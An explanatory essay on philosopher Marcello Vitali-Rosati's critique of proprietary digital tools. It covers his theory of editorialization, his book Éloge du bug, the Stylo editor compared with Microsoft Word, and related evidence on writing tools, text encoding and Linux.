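# Marcello Vitali-Rosati's critique of opaque platforms and proprietary digital infrastructure

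## Who Vitali-Rosati is and what he argues

Marcello Vitali-Rosati is a philosopher at the Université de Montréal who writes about how digital technology affects writing, publishing and knowledge. He argues that a few large companies, through their software and online services, now make many decisions that should belong to users, and that most users don't notice because these products work so smoothly. His essay *Éloge du bug* ("In Praise of the Bug"), published in French in May 2024, makes this argument for general readers. He developed the ideas earlier, alongside his work on scholarly publishing, where he also builds software, including Stylo, a text editor for academics that he contrasts with Microsoft Word.

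Vitali-Rosati trained in philosophy and literature and took his doctorate from the University of Pisa and Paris IV (the Sorbonne), according to his IGI Global author profile, *Marcello Vitali-Rosati*. A 2003 book started from the work of Emmanuel Levinas, and a 2009 book used Maurice Merleau-Ponty, the French philosopher of the body and perception, to think about the virtual. He then published books on finding one's way in the virtual (2012) and on love, death and digital identity (2014). Merleau-Ponty's influence probably helps explain why Vitali-Rosati's later work stresses the material side of digital things.

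His post in Montréal is in the department of French-language literatures. By January 2026 he also held a chair in digital publishing at the University of Rouen, according to the programme of a meeting on ancient texts, Antiqui.TXTes' *Table ronde 2* (2026). Besides Stylo, he runs platforms for journals and enriched monographs, and a collaborative online edition of the Greek Anthology, a large collection of ancient Greek poems.

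Much of this happens at the Research Laboratory on Digital Textualities, which he leads in Montréal. Its members start from the idea that digital space consists of writing. Profiles, database entries and lines of code are all writing, and even a click leaves a written trace. One of the lab's projects, Journal 2.0, brought six humanities journals together with Érudit and OpenEdition, the two largest online distributors of such journals in French, to work out what a scholarly journal should be on the web. Vitali-Rosati therefore runs platforms himself, and has to make the choices about formats and interfaces that he accuses others of making out of sight.

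### Platforms, proprietary software and free software

A platform is an online service where a firm sets the terms on which other people communicate, work or publish. Facebook and Amazon's marketplace are examples. Users supply most of the content, but the firm decides what a profile may contain, the order in which posts appear and whom to exclude.

Software is proprietary when its owner restricts copying and modification. The owner usually also keeps the source code closed. Source code is the human-readable text that programmers write to tell the computer what to do. Microsoft Word, for example, is proprietary. Someone outside the company can see what Word does to a document but cannot read the source code to learn why.

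Free software, by contrast, lets anyone run, study, change and share it. "Free" refers to these permissions, not to the price. WhatsApp costs nothing but is proprietary, while a company may charge for a copy of Linux, a free operating system (the software on which all the other programs on a computer run). A platform can also run on free software without being open. Many large online services run on Linux, but their users cannot see how the service ranks or filters what they read.

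GAFAM, finally, stands for Google, Apple, Facebook (now Meta), Amazon and Microsoft. French writers use it roughly as English speakers use "Big Tech".

### Editorialization

Before the book on bugs, Vitali-Rosati was best known among French-speaking scholars for his work on editorialization. In English, to editorialize is to slip opinion into the reporting of facts. The French *éditorialisation* has a wider sense, which Vitali-Rosati (2016) worked out in *Qu'est-ce que l'éditorialisation ?* after running a seminar with Nicolas Sauret for eight years. He defines it as the set of dynamics that produce and structure digital space, and he takes these dynamics to be interactions between what people do, individually or together, and a particular digital environment. People build the digital world by posting, tagging, linking, ranking and searching, and their tools shape what they build. He calls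 the environment prescriptive because it determines the form of whatever it hosts. Whoever controls the tools therefore helps to build the space in which everyone else reads and writes.

His main example is a hypothetical website on bird flu that the Canadian government commissions. Experts choose the texts, draw the graphs and design the pages, which Vitali-Rosati calls curation. Readers then comment, copy passages to other sites and link back, and search engines index and rank the pages. Over months or years the site becomes more or less visible and trusted on the web, and its official editors decide only part of that. He calls the entire process editorialization. Scholarly articles go through it too. In print, the editors' work ends when the issue goes to press, but online, a high place in Google's results can matter as much as a place on the cover once did. He grants that editors never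 controlled the bookshop window either, and he treats the change as one of degree.

He also tries a much broader sense of the word, in which existing in a connected world means being editorialized. A restaurant, for instance, has to appear on TripAdvisor, Google Maps or a similar service that relates it to a territory and to other restaurants. Vitali-Rosati concedes that this version is too vague to be much use, since it is hard to think of anything it leaves out. His final definition keeps only the idea that digital space is the mixture of online environments and the rest of the world, in which people live.

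Vitali-Rosati argues that culture and technology change each other. He explicitly rejects technological determinism, the view that machines develop by their own logic and culture follows. His evidence is the hashtag. Twitter's designers had made no provision for keywords, but one user began putting a # in front of certain words, others copied the habit, and the company had to adapt its platform to them. Users can therefore sometimes reshape a tool. If they couldn't, there would be little point in the later book's call to act.

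In *On Editorialization*, his first book in English, Vitali-Rosati (2018) applies the idea to authority. He maintains that digital space is material and well structured and has its own forms of authority, although people often describe the web as a place where hierarchies have flattened. Editorialization is one of the main processes that create these forms of authority. The political implication is that if a few private companies own most of that space, their values will tend to shape it, while scholars who build their own tools and platforms make it possible for other values to shape it too.

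### *Éloge du bug*

The full title translates as "In Praise of the Bug: Being Free in the Digital Age". Zones, an imprint of the Paris publisher La Découverte, published it as a 208-page paperback. The Research Laboratory on Digital Textualities' *Publication of the essay Éloge du bug* (2024) gave the publication date as 7 May and announced both print and online versions.

Vitali-Rosati begins the introduction to his book with the sentence "I have no smartphone" (translated into English). Estelle Debouy, of the University of Poitiers, found this a surprising admission from a professor who specialises in digital culture. Her review, *Elogio del bug* (Debouy 2024), which a Uruguayan journal published in Spanish translation, summarises the book chapter by chapter. Vitali-Rosati has kept to his position since. In March 2026 he took part in a Radio-Canada programme on living without a smartphone,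 where, according to his laboratory's Zotero bibliography, he denounced the monopoly of technology giants that impose their applications on people.

According to Debouy, the book (Vitali-Rosati, 2024) aims to show that malfunctions push people to find out what lies behind the flawless running of applications and platforms, and so offer a way out of their alienation. According to the publisher's blurb, Vitali-Rosati opposes a "functional imperative", the demand that technology simply work. The book reads much like a philosophical tale, and each of its five chapters starts from a story.

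The first opens with Kafka's *Metamorphosis*, in which everything goes wrong in the hero's day. Vitali-Rosati uses the story to question the value his readers place on efficiency. His everyday examples are email, the dominance of programs like Word and Zoom, and the management of work and of health data. According to Debouy, Vitali-Rosati regrets that in each case the search for efficiency has led people to give up other things, including intellectual freedom and the right of access to data.

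In the second chapter, Vitali-Rosati uses the story of Aladdin to explain why they accepted this so easily. The large firms supply simple, intuitive tools that grant wishes as the lamp does, and the owner of a magic lamp has no reason to ask how it works or whose idea of the world went into it. He contrasts this with what he calls digital literacy, the ability to understand and choose one's digital surroundings and to work out critically what one needs from them.

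The third story in Debouy's list is Sergio Leone's western *Once Upon a Time in the West*, and the matching chapter is about taking back the physical side of technology. Vitali-Rosati attacks a "rhetoric of immateriality" that makes digital services sound as if they had no physical form. He thinks this rhetoric is hard to abandon in a culture that has looked down on matter since Plato.

In the fourth chapter, which deals with bugs themselves, Vitali-Rosati uses an episode from Plato's *Symposium* in which, in his deliberately provocative phrase, Socrates himself malfunctions. He likens the bug to Socrates' *daimon*, the inner voice that used to hold the philosopher back. Debouy's example of a useful bug is the garbled "Ã©dition" that a browser sometimes displays in place of *édition*, which reminds a French reader that the first systems for encoding text could not represent French accents.

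In the last chapter, Vitali-Rosati starts from Henry Ford's memoir *My Life and Work*. He reads Ford as believing that people gain freedom by depending on machines. Vitali-Rosati prefers Epicurus, the Greek philosopher who taught in a garden, and proposes that people cultivate a "digital garden" by choosing connections, devices, applications and platforms that suit their own needs and views of the world, much as they arrange a home. He means the garden to be shared. Free software has a particular use in it because people who try it discover that there are several models of how a tool can work, some more complex than others, and that they can act on these models.

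Debouy's review is sympathetic and does not criticize the argument. Its only complaint is that the publisher's gender-inclusive French spelling is ugly and tiring to read.

### The argument in steps

Without the stories, what Vitali-Rosati argues in the book and in the earlier work on editorialization comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. Digital tools are not neutral. They give form to what people write, find and exchange with them.
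2. Commercial tools hide their workings from the people who use them.
3. Ease of use discourages inspection. People seldom look into a tool that gives them what they want at once.
4. Dependence on such tools therefore hands political and intellectual choices to the firms that own them.

Conclusion: freedom in a digital society requires digital literacy and a real choice of tools.

The first premise briefly restates the 2016 account of the prescriptive environment, and it covers every tool, including the free ones. Stylo shapes a text just as Word does. For Vitali-Rosati, commercial tools differ because they conceal what they do. A user of free software can in principle find out what the program is doing and change it, or ask someone more skilled to do so, whereas the owner of a closed program prevents this.

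But concealment alone would not explain why so few people object. The premise about ease, which sums up the Aladdin chapter, explains this by claiming that people stop asking questions when things work smoothly. If that is right, a breakdown may start them asking again, which is the idea behind the book's odd title.

The fourth premise depends on the other three, which is why it contains the word "therefore". If tools were neutral, a firm would gain no influence over anyone's thinking by supplying them. If their workings were open and people did look into them, the firm would still have influence, but users could see and challenge it. Given all three premises, using a product becomes, in the English wording of the laboratory's notice, a "widespread delegation of political, ethical, cultural, and social choices to private operators". As "delegation" suggests, Vitali-Rosati objects less to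 firms seizing these decisions than to people handing them over in exchange for solutions that work, mostly without knowing that there was anything to decide.

The conclusion calls for both understanding software and being able to choose it, because neither is enough alone. Someone who understands Word perfectly but has to use it at work gains little freedom from that knowledge. And if people can choose among ten programs but don't know how they differ, they will probably take the easiest one.

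Vitali-Rosati wants people to use a variety of digital tools rather than all move to one better replacement. He told the French magazine *Usbek & Rica* that the idea is "not to have one digital world, but to have several", and with them several ways of interpreting the world (*Interview with Marcello Vitali-Rosati on Usbek&Rica*, 2024, translated by his laboratory). By that standard, a university that made all its staff switch from Word to one free-software program would solve the problem of closed code but give them no more choice than before.

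## How a word processor shapes scholarly writing

Most humanities scholars write in Microsoft Word and send journals a docx file, Word's file format. In a 2020 article in French, Vitali-Rosati and three members of his team, Nicolas Sauret, Antoine Fauchié and Margot Mellet, argued that this harms scholarship. They were also presenting Stylo, so they were not neutral. But other people can check most of what they say about Word, so it is a good test of Vitali-Rosati's broader claim that digital tools shape what people write.

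The four authors think that a writing tool influences how scholars structure their texts, who can find and read them, and how long they stay readable. Word, which Microsoft designed for every kind of user, does badly on all three, in their view. Its documents carry few labels that other software can use to identify what each passage is, so search tools have little information to use. Journal editors then spend long hours adding the labels and correcting errors. Docx files will stay readable only while Microsoft chooses to maintain the format, and preserving old texts isn't a company's main purpose.

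Few scholars compared Word with the alternatives. In *Writing Tools*, a short history, Mahlow (2023) argues that Word became dominant mainly because it came with many new PCs. Anyone who preferred another program had to buy and install it. Universities, co-authors and publishers came to expect Word files, and the designers of later programs, including the first Google Docs, imitated Word's look.

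### Two illusions

Word is a WYSIWYG editor, short for "what you see is what you get". The screen shows the text roughly as it will look on paper, and the writer works on that appearance, for instance by making a title bigger. In a WYSIWYM editor ("what you see is what you mean"), the writer marks what each part of the text is, such as a title, a quotation or a note, and can leave its appearance to the publisher.

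The authors argue that WYSIWYG creates two illusions. One is that nothing stands between the screen and the printed page. But Word turns each action into codes that the writer doesn't see. The journal often then converts the file and imports it into InDesign, a commercial layout program, where someone restructures the text and lays it out again. So Word seems to bring the writer closer to the finished document but adds steps that affect the content. Such a step can be called hidden mediation, because the software does something between the writer and the result without showing it.

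Word also creates an illusion of literacy. It lets anyone choose a page template, set the margins and pick a typeface, which gives people with no training the impression that they can do a publisher's job. The authors see this as a slight to five centuries of typographic skill. Their objection has a practical basis, though it sounds a little like a profession protecting itself. An author who spends an afternoon adjusting margins has usually wasted the time, because the journal will replace them with its own.

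### One title in three files

Suppose an article has a section called "Sources and method". In Word, the author can make the title large and bold by hand, or apply Heading 2, one of Word's built-in styles for titles. In Markdown, a simple way of marking up plain text, the author can type two hash signs before the words to make them a second-level title. The two Word titles can look identical on the screen even though the files differ.

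| How the author makes the title | What the file records | What other software can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Large and bold by hand in Word | `<w:b/>` and `<w:sz w:val="32"/>`, meaning bold, 16-point type | The appearance. It has to guess that this is a title |
| Heading 2 style in Word | `<w:pStyle w:val="Heading2"/>` | A second-level title |
| Markdown | `## Sources and method` | A second-level title |

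The difference matters when the publisher turns the article into a web page. If the title was made with a style or hash signs, a converter can mark it as a second-level heading in the page's HTML. A journal can then use the heading to build a table of contents automatically, search engines can use it to identify the section's topic, and blind readers can use their software to jump between sections. A title formatted by hand normally becomes an ordinary paragraph in bold. Software can be set to treat short bold lines as titles, but such a line might equally be a warning or an emphasised sentence, so an editor has to check.

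This supports the authors' complaint about lost structure but also shows that they overstate it. They write that Word's format attaches only a visual style to a title and never encodes its meaning. That is wrong for a title in the Heading 2 style, because the docx file holds the same information as the Markdown file.

Their case is stronger for finer distinctions. In their example, a sentence defines a sign, and its author labels the whole sentence as a definition and the word "sign" as a concept. Stylo can record both labels, one inside the other. Word has no built-in style for a concept. A user can create one, but Word applies only one character style to any stretch of text, so marking a concept inside a definition requires another method. A label like "concept" is useful only once publishers agree on what to do with it.

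### How Stylo works

Stylo, the team's alternative, is a WYSIWYM editor that runs in a web browser. Each document consists of three source files, all in plain text:

- The body of the article is in Markdown. A hash sign marks a main title, two mark a subtitle, and an angle bracket at the start of a line marks a quotation.
- The metadata, meaning information about the article such as its title, authors and keywords, is in YAML, a format that pairs names with values (`lang: fr` says that the text is in French).
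- The bibliography is in BibTeX, which stores each reference as an entry with separate fields for author, title, date and so on. The author cites a work by typing its key, for example `[@goody1979]`. Stylo can fetch the entries from Zotero, a free program for managing references.

Several programs then convert these files into publishable formats. Pandoc, a free document converter, combines them into a web page that keeps the author's labels. A script written in XSLT, a language for transforming tagged documents, can convert that page to the XML format a particular distributor requires, and the distributor's software checks whether the result follows its rules. Pandoc can also produce a PDF from the same sources. An editor can therefore correct a name once in the source file, and the next export will update every version.

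Stylo also mediates writing in many ways, and most of its users will probably never read an XSLT rule. But they could, because Stylo is free software, and authors can take the three files and work on them in other programs.

The Stylo project began in 2016. Anyone with an account at Huma-Num, a large French research infrastructure, has been able to use the editor since November 2020, according to the Research Laboratory on Digital Textualities' *Stylo text editor now available on Huma-Num* (2020). Version 3.0 followed in 2023 and allowed several people to edit a document at once. Delannay, Fauchié and Vitali-Rosati (2024) explain in *What's new in Stylo?* that users accustomed to Google Docs had asked for this. The same version could export docx files, so authors who stop using Word can still work with journals that use it.

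Adoption of Stylo looks modest. The Research Laboratory on Digital Textualities names three journals that use it in their production, *Sens public*, *Lampadaire* and *Imaginations*, and mentions other journals, individual authors and students. The laboratory still calls Stylo a "prototype tool". Development continues, and at a workshop on *The future of Stylo* (2024) the laboratory saw a need for separate versions where it could test new features, including ones that use language models, without disturbing the stable version that people rely on.

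Members of the wider team have also built three website generators that draw on texts in Stylo, one for journals and blogs, one for monographs and one for research projects. In *Le Crieur, le Pressoir et TowSty*, a 2026 conference paper on these generators, Chaix, Dehut and colleagues report that a project on autobiography now uses Stylo to encode dictionary entries. They acknowledge that WYSIWYM tools demand skills that can be hard to acquire, and that humanities scholars have made little use of the best-known one, LaTeX, because they are used to word processors. They present Stylo as a compromise, with a graphical interface for people who don't want to learn much code.

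### The format, its owner and its users

The 2020 article treats docx as Microsoft's proprietary format and warns that nothing guarantees access to docx files in the future. It leaves out that the format had been an international standard since 2008, when the International Organization for Standardization (ISO 2008) published a specification whose first part alone runs to 5,560 pages. A docx file is a zipped folder of tagged text. Anyone who changes its extension to .zip can open it and find the tags in the table above.

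Librarians welcomed the docx standard. Library of Congress staff sat on a committee that worked on it, and the library expected it to make preservation easier. So many docx files now exist that other software makers would have a strong reason to keep supporting them even if Microsoft stopped. No format, including docx, is guaranteed to be readable in fifty years, but Markdown has the advantage that a person can read it without special software.

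Microsoft keeps more influence over docx than the word "standard" suggests. The specification has a Strict form and a Transitional one, which keeps older features so that old documents survive conversion. According to Wikipedia's article *Office Open XML*, Word has fully supported the Strict form since the 2013 edition but doesn't save in it by default. The essay *What Ooxml Transitional Tells Us About Format Sovereignty* objects that the Transitional form refers to undocumented quirks of Microsoft's programs from the 1990s, which makes it hard for outsiders to support fully. Microsoft also adds its own extensions to docx but documents them publicly in *Word, Excel, and PowerPoint Standards Support*.

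Habit explains much of the rest. No company prevents authors from using Heading 2, which gives the publisher a proper title. Introducing a French translation of an essay against Word, a group of teachers complained that few pupils left school able to use a word processor correctly and that people still treated it as an improved typewriter (rboulle (2013), in *Pourquoi Microsoft Word doit mourir ?*). Their complaint is based on classroom impressions rather than a survey, but it will be familiar to many people who edit manuscripts.

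Still, Word's design encourages the habit. The bold button is always in view, it gives the result the author wanted, and Word doesn't warn that a title formatted this way is only a bold line. Markdown encourages authors to mark titles as titles, because typing two hash signs is the easiest way to make one. But a careless author can still put a title in bold instead.

The authors are largely right about what happens to the structure of manuscripts, but too quick to blame the file format. A journal that supplied a Word template and insisted on named styles would recover many of its titles without asking anyone to switch programs. The two sorts of editor are also becoming less distinct. LibreOffice, a free office suite with a WYSIWYG word processor, has been able to save documents as Markdown since version 26.2, according to LinuxFr, a French site about free software. Neither change would open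 Word's source code, so Vitali-Rosati's objection to closed software would remain.

### Word against LaTeX

Changing tools also has drawbacks, which psychologists have tried to measure. In *An Efficiency Comparison of Document Preparation Systems Used in Academic Research*, Knauff and Nejasmic (2014) compared Word with LaTeX, a free typesetting system popular in mathematics and physics. LaTeX users type commands that identify each part of a text, and they see the finished page only after the program has processed the text.

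The 40 participants were researchers and advanced students from six German universities, split evenly into Word novices, Word experts, LaTeX novices and LaTeX experts. Novices had under 500 hours of experience with their program and experts over 1,000. Everyone worked on their own computer with the system they normally used. They had 30 minutes to reproduce each of three printed texts: one of plain prose, one with a table and one with equations. The researchers counted the words and the mistakes, and offered cash prizes to the best performers in each group.

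On the plain prose, Word users produced 355 words on average and LaTeX users 279. Word users made about 10 formatting errors and typos each, and LaTeX users made about 17. Even the Word novices made fewer than the LaTeX experts. Word users also did better on the text with a table. On the equations, LaTeX users wrote more and made fewer formatting errors, but they made more spelling and grammar mistakes. LaTeX users enjoyed their work more and found it less tiring and frustrating. Knauff and Nejasmic suspected that people who had put great effort into learning a program were persuading themselves that it was good. They recommended that leading journals accept LaTeX only for papers with enough mathematics to justify it.

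Critics responded within days. Wilke (2014), in *Post-publication review of the PLOS ONE paper comparing MS Word and LaTeX*, objected that it makes no sense to compare a text editor with a file format, since people write LaTeX in many editors. By the study's own account, its results reflect those editors as well as LaTeX. Pouzat (2014), who re-analysed the data, guessed that some LaTeX users had tried to copy the exact layout of the printed page. LaTeX isn't designed to do that quickly, so if the guess is right, the task favoured Word.

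A bigger limitation for the present question is that the participants only copied texts. They didn't compose an argument, reorganise a draft or manage a bibliography. The researchers also didn't examine how much structure the files contained or how easily a publisher could reuse them. They didn't assign people to a program at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways, and they didn't test Markdown, which is much simpler than LaTeX. They did show that WYSIWYG has a real advantage when someone wants to reproduce the look of a page, and that experience doesn't always remove it.

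Knauff and Nejasmic's discussion includes a point that supports Vitali-Rosati. They accept that a well-made LaTeX file is much easier for a publisher to process than other submissions, but object that preparing it takes up the author's time. The 2020 article describes what happens when editors have to repair what authors have left out. Someone has to do this work, and Vitali-Rosati would give more of it to authors because he thinks that deciding what each part of a text is belongs to scholarship, though an author with a deadline may reasonably disagree.

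### Does a writing tool change how people think?

The effects described so far are on documents, and anyone can confirm them by opening a file. The 2020 article goes further and examines how new forms of writing structure thought. It cites the British anthropologist Jack Goody, who argued that the arrival of writing made new forms of abstract reasoning possible. Lists and tables, which were among his main examples, fix words side by side so that people can compare and sort them in ways that are difficult in speech. If writing can change how people reason, the particular tool they write with might do so too.

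Goody's idea is hard to test on individuals, because most people learn to write at school, where they also learn much else. In *Literacy without Schooling*, Scribner and Cole (1978) avoided this problem by studying the Vai of Liberia, who had invented their own script about 150 years earlier. Between 20 and 25 percent of Vai men could read and write the script, which they learned outside school and without professional teachers. The two psychologists could therefore compare unschooled people who could write with unschooled people who could not.

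They began by giving questionnaires and tests to more than 700 adults. In some tests, people sorted things into groups or reasoned from verbal premises, tasks that other psychologists had thought especially sensitive to literacy. People with more schooling did better, but those who knew only the Vai script did no better than people who couldn't read at all.

Scribner and Cole next tested a hypothesis they took from Goody, that learning to write teaches people to analyse language. They asked participants to define words, explain grammatical mistakes and draw conclusions from syllogisms. Readers of the script did slightly better on a few tasks, such as saying what was wrong with an ungrammatical sentence. But a person who did well on one task was hardly more likely to do well on another, which would be surprising if literacy had given them a general skill.

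Scribner and Cole then changed their approach and looked at what the Vai used writing for, which was mostly letters. A literate man might send and receive from one to forty a month. Since a letter has to make sense to someone far away, the researchers taught people a simple board game and asked them to explain it to a listener who had never seen it. Men who knew the script gave much fuller explanations, both face to face and in a dictated letter. They usually began, as Vai letters do, by saying what the message was about.

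Another test drew on how people read Vai, which has no spaces between words, so readers sound out strings of syllables until they make sense. Advanced readers understood recorded sentences better than everyone else when the speaker broke them into syllables, but not when the speaker paused between whole words. Reading and writing had changed what people could do, but only in tasks close to the ones they practised.

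This doesn't refute Goody. He was writing about the effects of literacy on whole societies over centuries, and Scribner and Cole warn against confusing those with its effects on one person. The Vai also used their script for only a few purposes, and Scribner and Cole expected skills to spread more widely where people use writing for more things. Goody worked with them on a paper about the Vai.

The Vai finding weakens the inference from Goody's claims about writing to claims about Word. Learning to write is a far bigger change than switching editors. If it didn't improve the Vai's reasoning in general, replacing Word with Stylo would be unlikely to improve professors'. A narrower effect is more plausible. Writers who have to label every definition may start to notice when a paragraph lacks one, and seeing the text as a list of titles may help them plan its sections.

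There is little direct evidence either way. The 2020 article reports that hardly anyone has studied writing software in particular, with the notable exception of Matthew Kirschenbaum's history of word processing among literary authors, and Mahlow observes that research on writing only occasionally considers the tool. Researchers could run a simple experiment in which students are randomly assigned to write the same essay in Word or Stylo, after equal training, and readers judge the arguments without knowing which program each student used.

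## Why he distrusts easy tools and values bugs

Most scholars find Word easy to use, and Vitali-Rosati regards that ease as part of the problem. In *Éloge du bug* he extends this complaint to digital products in general. He argues that people judge these products by whether they work and so stop asking anything else about them.

### Tools that simply work

He uses the term "functional imperative" for the demand that technology simply work. The Research Laboratory on Digital Textualities introduces the idea with a smartphone advertisement whose slogan is "It just works". A tool can only work for some purpose, so someone who asks only whether it works has already accepted that purpose.

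Health data is one of the book's examples. Suppose a hospital buys a new records system. It works for the managers if it passes files quickly between departments. A patient may want to read her own file or know who else has opened it, but the system can meet all the managers' targets without allowing either. Under the functional imperative, her requests look like a distraction from getting the system running.

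The rhetoric of immateriality makes digital services sound weightless, which hides the machines, formats, labour and owners behind them. A photo in "the cloud", for example, is on a disk in a particular building, in a file format somebody chose, under an account a company can close. According to the publisher's blurb for Vitali-Rosati's book, a promise to free people from material tasks ends up subjecting them to a handful of platforms. This rhetoric and the functional imperative reinforce each other. People who think a service has no physical parts won't look for them, and while it runs smoothly they have no reason to.

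This explains the comparison with Aladdin, who gets his wish and never asks how the lamp works. The comparison is imperfect, since the genie obeys whoever holds the lamp, while a commercial platform also serves its owner, for instance by collecting data about the user. But the tale also contains a warning that fits Vitali-Rosati's argument well, when Aladdin's wife, who doesn't know what the old lamp can do, happily exchanges it for a shiny new one.

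### The case against "intuitive" tools

In 2023 Vitali-Rosati gave a lecture in Niort titled "If It Is 'Intuitive', It Is Dumb". Its deliberately provocative abstract, in Écritures numériques' *Keynote Speaker Conference at the Université catholique de l'Ouest*, reads "if it's easy it's dangerous, if it's simple it's flat". He accuses GAFAM of making people believe that tools are neutral and naturally offer solutions. He argues that calling a tool intuitive means its users don't reflect, and that being subjected is more relaxing than thinking critically, which is exhausting.

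The abstract goes from "intuitive" to "unreflective" without stating the premises that connect them. The premises below are a reconstruction in the spirit of his other work.

*An interface feels intuitive when it matches a model the user has already learned.* Jef Raskin, who started Apple's Macintosh project, argued this in *Intuitive Equals Familiar* (1994). He had given a mouse to a teacher from Finland who had used computers but had never seen a mouse. She waved it in the air, turned it over and played with the ball underneath, then gave up and asked how it worked. People now call the mouse intuitive because they learned to use it long ago. Some interface features, such as a big red button that draws the eye, may need no learning, but Raskin's point holds for most of what people do on a computer.

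*Someone chose that model.* The files and folders on a computer screen imitate an office because designers at Xerox and elsewhere were building machines for office workers. Phones mostly hide files and show a grid of apps. In *Facile à utiliser, Bug ou Feature?*, published on a French free-software site, FDF (2023) complained that lycée pupils who constantly used phones and tablets couldn't tell a file from a program. That is one person's impression, but it fits the premise, since phone owners have little reason to learn the difference. The premise also applies beyond GAFAM, since most versions of Linux use folders too.

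The weakest step in the argument is the claim that ease removes the occasion to question the model. Smooth running removes one common reason to examine a tool, but a price rise or a colleague who uses something different may also prompt the question. Vitali-Rosati himself objects to the illusion of literacy that Word creates when it is working properly.

So the argument supports only the conclusion that ease tends to make people forget that a tool could have been otherwise. Vitali-Rosati goes further in the abstract of an earlier lecture, in Écritures numériques' *Digital Humanities Conference Series* (2022), where he calls simplicity, intuitiveness and standardised beauty signs of growing digital incompetence and praises design that is "non-intuitive, ugly, and complicated". But difficulty and openness are different properties. Plenty of accounting software is both hard to use and closed,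 and struggling with it teaches users little beyond how to find its functions. Firefox, a free web browser, is about as easy to use as Google's Chrome, and anyone can read its source code.

### The bug as Socrates' inner voice

For Vitali-Rosati, a bug is a malfunction that interrupts use and so makes the tool visible. He discussed the word in December 2024 on a podcast, High Theory's *Bug* (2024). It originally meant an insect or a frightening ghost, then a mechanical fault, and later a computer fault. In 1947 a technician found a moth between the contacts of a relay in the Harvard Mark II computer, a vivid reminder that computers are physical objects. The moth is taped into the logbook of Grace Hopper, a pioneer of computing, beside the words "first actual case of bug being found", as Schuppli (2008) recounts in *Of Mice Moths and Men Machines*. The note is a joke that depends on engineers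 already calling faults bugs, as Edison did, according to notes on the podcast by ufuksfk (2024).

The comparison with Socrates depends on his *daimon*, which he describes in Plato's *Apology* as a voice that sometimes stops him from doing what he is about to do but never tells him what to do instead. A bug similarly halts the work without explaining anything, which gives the user a chance to ask whether the work was worth doing. The episode Vitali-Rosati uses from the *Symposium* is probably the opening scene, where Socrates stops on the way to a dinner party and stands thinking in a neighbour's porch while the other guests start eating. ufuksfk's notes also contain the bolder claim that "the bug is philosophy".

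But Socrates was a philosopher, used to examining things, before the voice stopped him. He also trusted its silence. At the end of his trial he reasoned that his death couldn't be a bad thing, because the voice hadn't objected. Computer users who trusted silence this way would sometimes be badly wrong. In 2013 the German computer scientist David Kriesel found that some Xerox machines were changing numbers in the documents they scanned. He noticed because a scanned building plan showed the same area for several rooms of different sizes. The pages looked perfect, and the fault had existed for years.

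Iacobone (2023), in *Parasites at Work*, an essay on glitch art, distinguishes a glitch from the bug that causes it. A glitch is a minor malfunction that makes people question how a machine ordinarily runs. Vitali-Rosati's praise of bugs really applies to faults with visible symptoms. For example, the people affected by the Xerox fault learned nothing from it until someone noticed a symptom.

Vitali-Rosati's view of bugs is very close to Martin Heidegger's account of broken tools in *Being and Time* (1927). Heidegger observed that a carpenter who is hammering pays attention to the work and hardly notices the hammer. If the hammer breaks, the carpenter notices it, along with the whole arrangement of nails, boards and purposes to which it belonged. Someone who began with Levinas and Merleau-Ponty would certainly know the passage, but Debouy's summary and the podcast's description link the bug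 to Socrates and don't mention Heidegger, so the resemblance alone isn't good evidence that Vitali-Rosati borrowed the idea. Heidegger also claims less, because his carpenter discovers what the hammer was for, which he half knew already. Vitali-Rosati hopes that a computer user will discover how the tool works and whose interests it serves, which a breakdown alone can't show.

### What a garbled accent teaches

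The garbled "Ã©dition" in Debouy's review is simple enough to trace. Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255, and an encoding is a rule for turning characters into bytes. In Unicode, the standard catalogue of characters, é is number 233, or 11101001 in binary. UTF-8, the usual encoding on the web, splits these digits between two bytes. The first byte is the marker 110 followed by the first two digits, padded on the left with zeros, and the second is the marker 10 followed by the last six digits. The result is 11000011 10101001, which programmers write as C3 A9.

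Latin-1, an older encoding for western European languages, uses exactly one byte per character. A program that decodes text as Latin-1 therefore reads the bytes C3 A9 as two characters, Ã and ©.

| Character | Bytes in UTF-8 | What a program expecting Latin-1 shows |
|---|---|---|
| é | C3 A9 | Ã© |
| è | C3 A8 | Ã¨ |
| ç | C3 A7 | Ã§ |
| e | 65 | e |

UTF-8 and Latin-1 can both represent é, but the letter is garbled when one program writes the text in one encoding and another reads it in the other. Debouy traces the error to the early encodings and the dominance of English. That history is right, since ASCII, the American standard of the 1960s, had no accented letters, but it doesn't explain this error.

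The error is connected to the dominance of English, as the last row of the table shows. The designers of both encodings kept ASCII's numbers for unaccented letters so that existing text would remain valid. The English word "edition" therefore still displays correctly despite the error, but the French "édition" doesn't. English speakers can browse for years without noticing this bug, while French speakers used to see it all the time. This is a good example of what Vitali-Rosati means by a choice hidden in a tool.

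Someone who has never heard of encodings sees very little of this. The page looks broken, but the word is still legible, so most people will probably read on or reload the page. An attentive reader might notice that each accented letter has turned into two characters, the first always Ã, and guess that the computer stores accents differently. A web search for "Ã©" would quickly lead to an explanation. The bug can make readers wonder what happened, but they still have to care enough to look for an explanation that someone else has written.

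The fix for this bug is also awkward for Vitali-Rosati, who wants several digital worlds. The bug has become rarer because almost every website now uses UTF-8, which relies on a catalogue of characters maintained by a consortium whose members include Apple, Google and Microsoft. French readers benefited when everyone adopted this one standard. He could fairly reply that a public standard makes variety possible, because people can use different programs and still read each other's files. Stylo also depends on this compatibility.

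### Choosing a Linux distribution

Debouy also mentions Linux, which requires people to learn what a "distribution" is. Strictly speaking, Linux is only the kernel, the core program that controls the hardware. A distribution combines the kernel with an installer, a desktop, applications and a system for updating them. There are hundreds of distributions. Volunteers run Debian and have a written policy on which software counts as free. The company Canonical produces Ubuntu, which is based on Debian and aims to be easier for beginners.

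People who buy a Windows laptop never face this choice, because the manufacturer has installed the system for them. Those who want Linux have to compare distributions, and so learn that an operating system is a collection of parts that somebody selected and other people selected differently. They get much closer to the lesson Vitali-Rosati intends than the reader of "Ã©dition" does, because they can see the alternatives side by side.

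Nothing breaks in the Linux example, however, which suggests that people learn better from comparison than from failure. Debouy's summary covers tools that break and tools that become complex as if both had the same effect. The Linux example also has limits. People who install Linux are usually already curious about computers, and a beginner can simply take the distribution a friend recommends. Android phones also use the Linux kernel, and most of their owners have never had to think about it.

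### Objections to praising difficulty

The objections that follow rest on general considerations and on research into how people use devices, not on reviews of the book.

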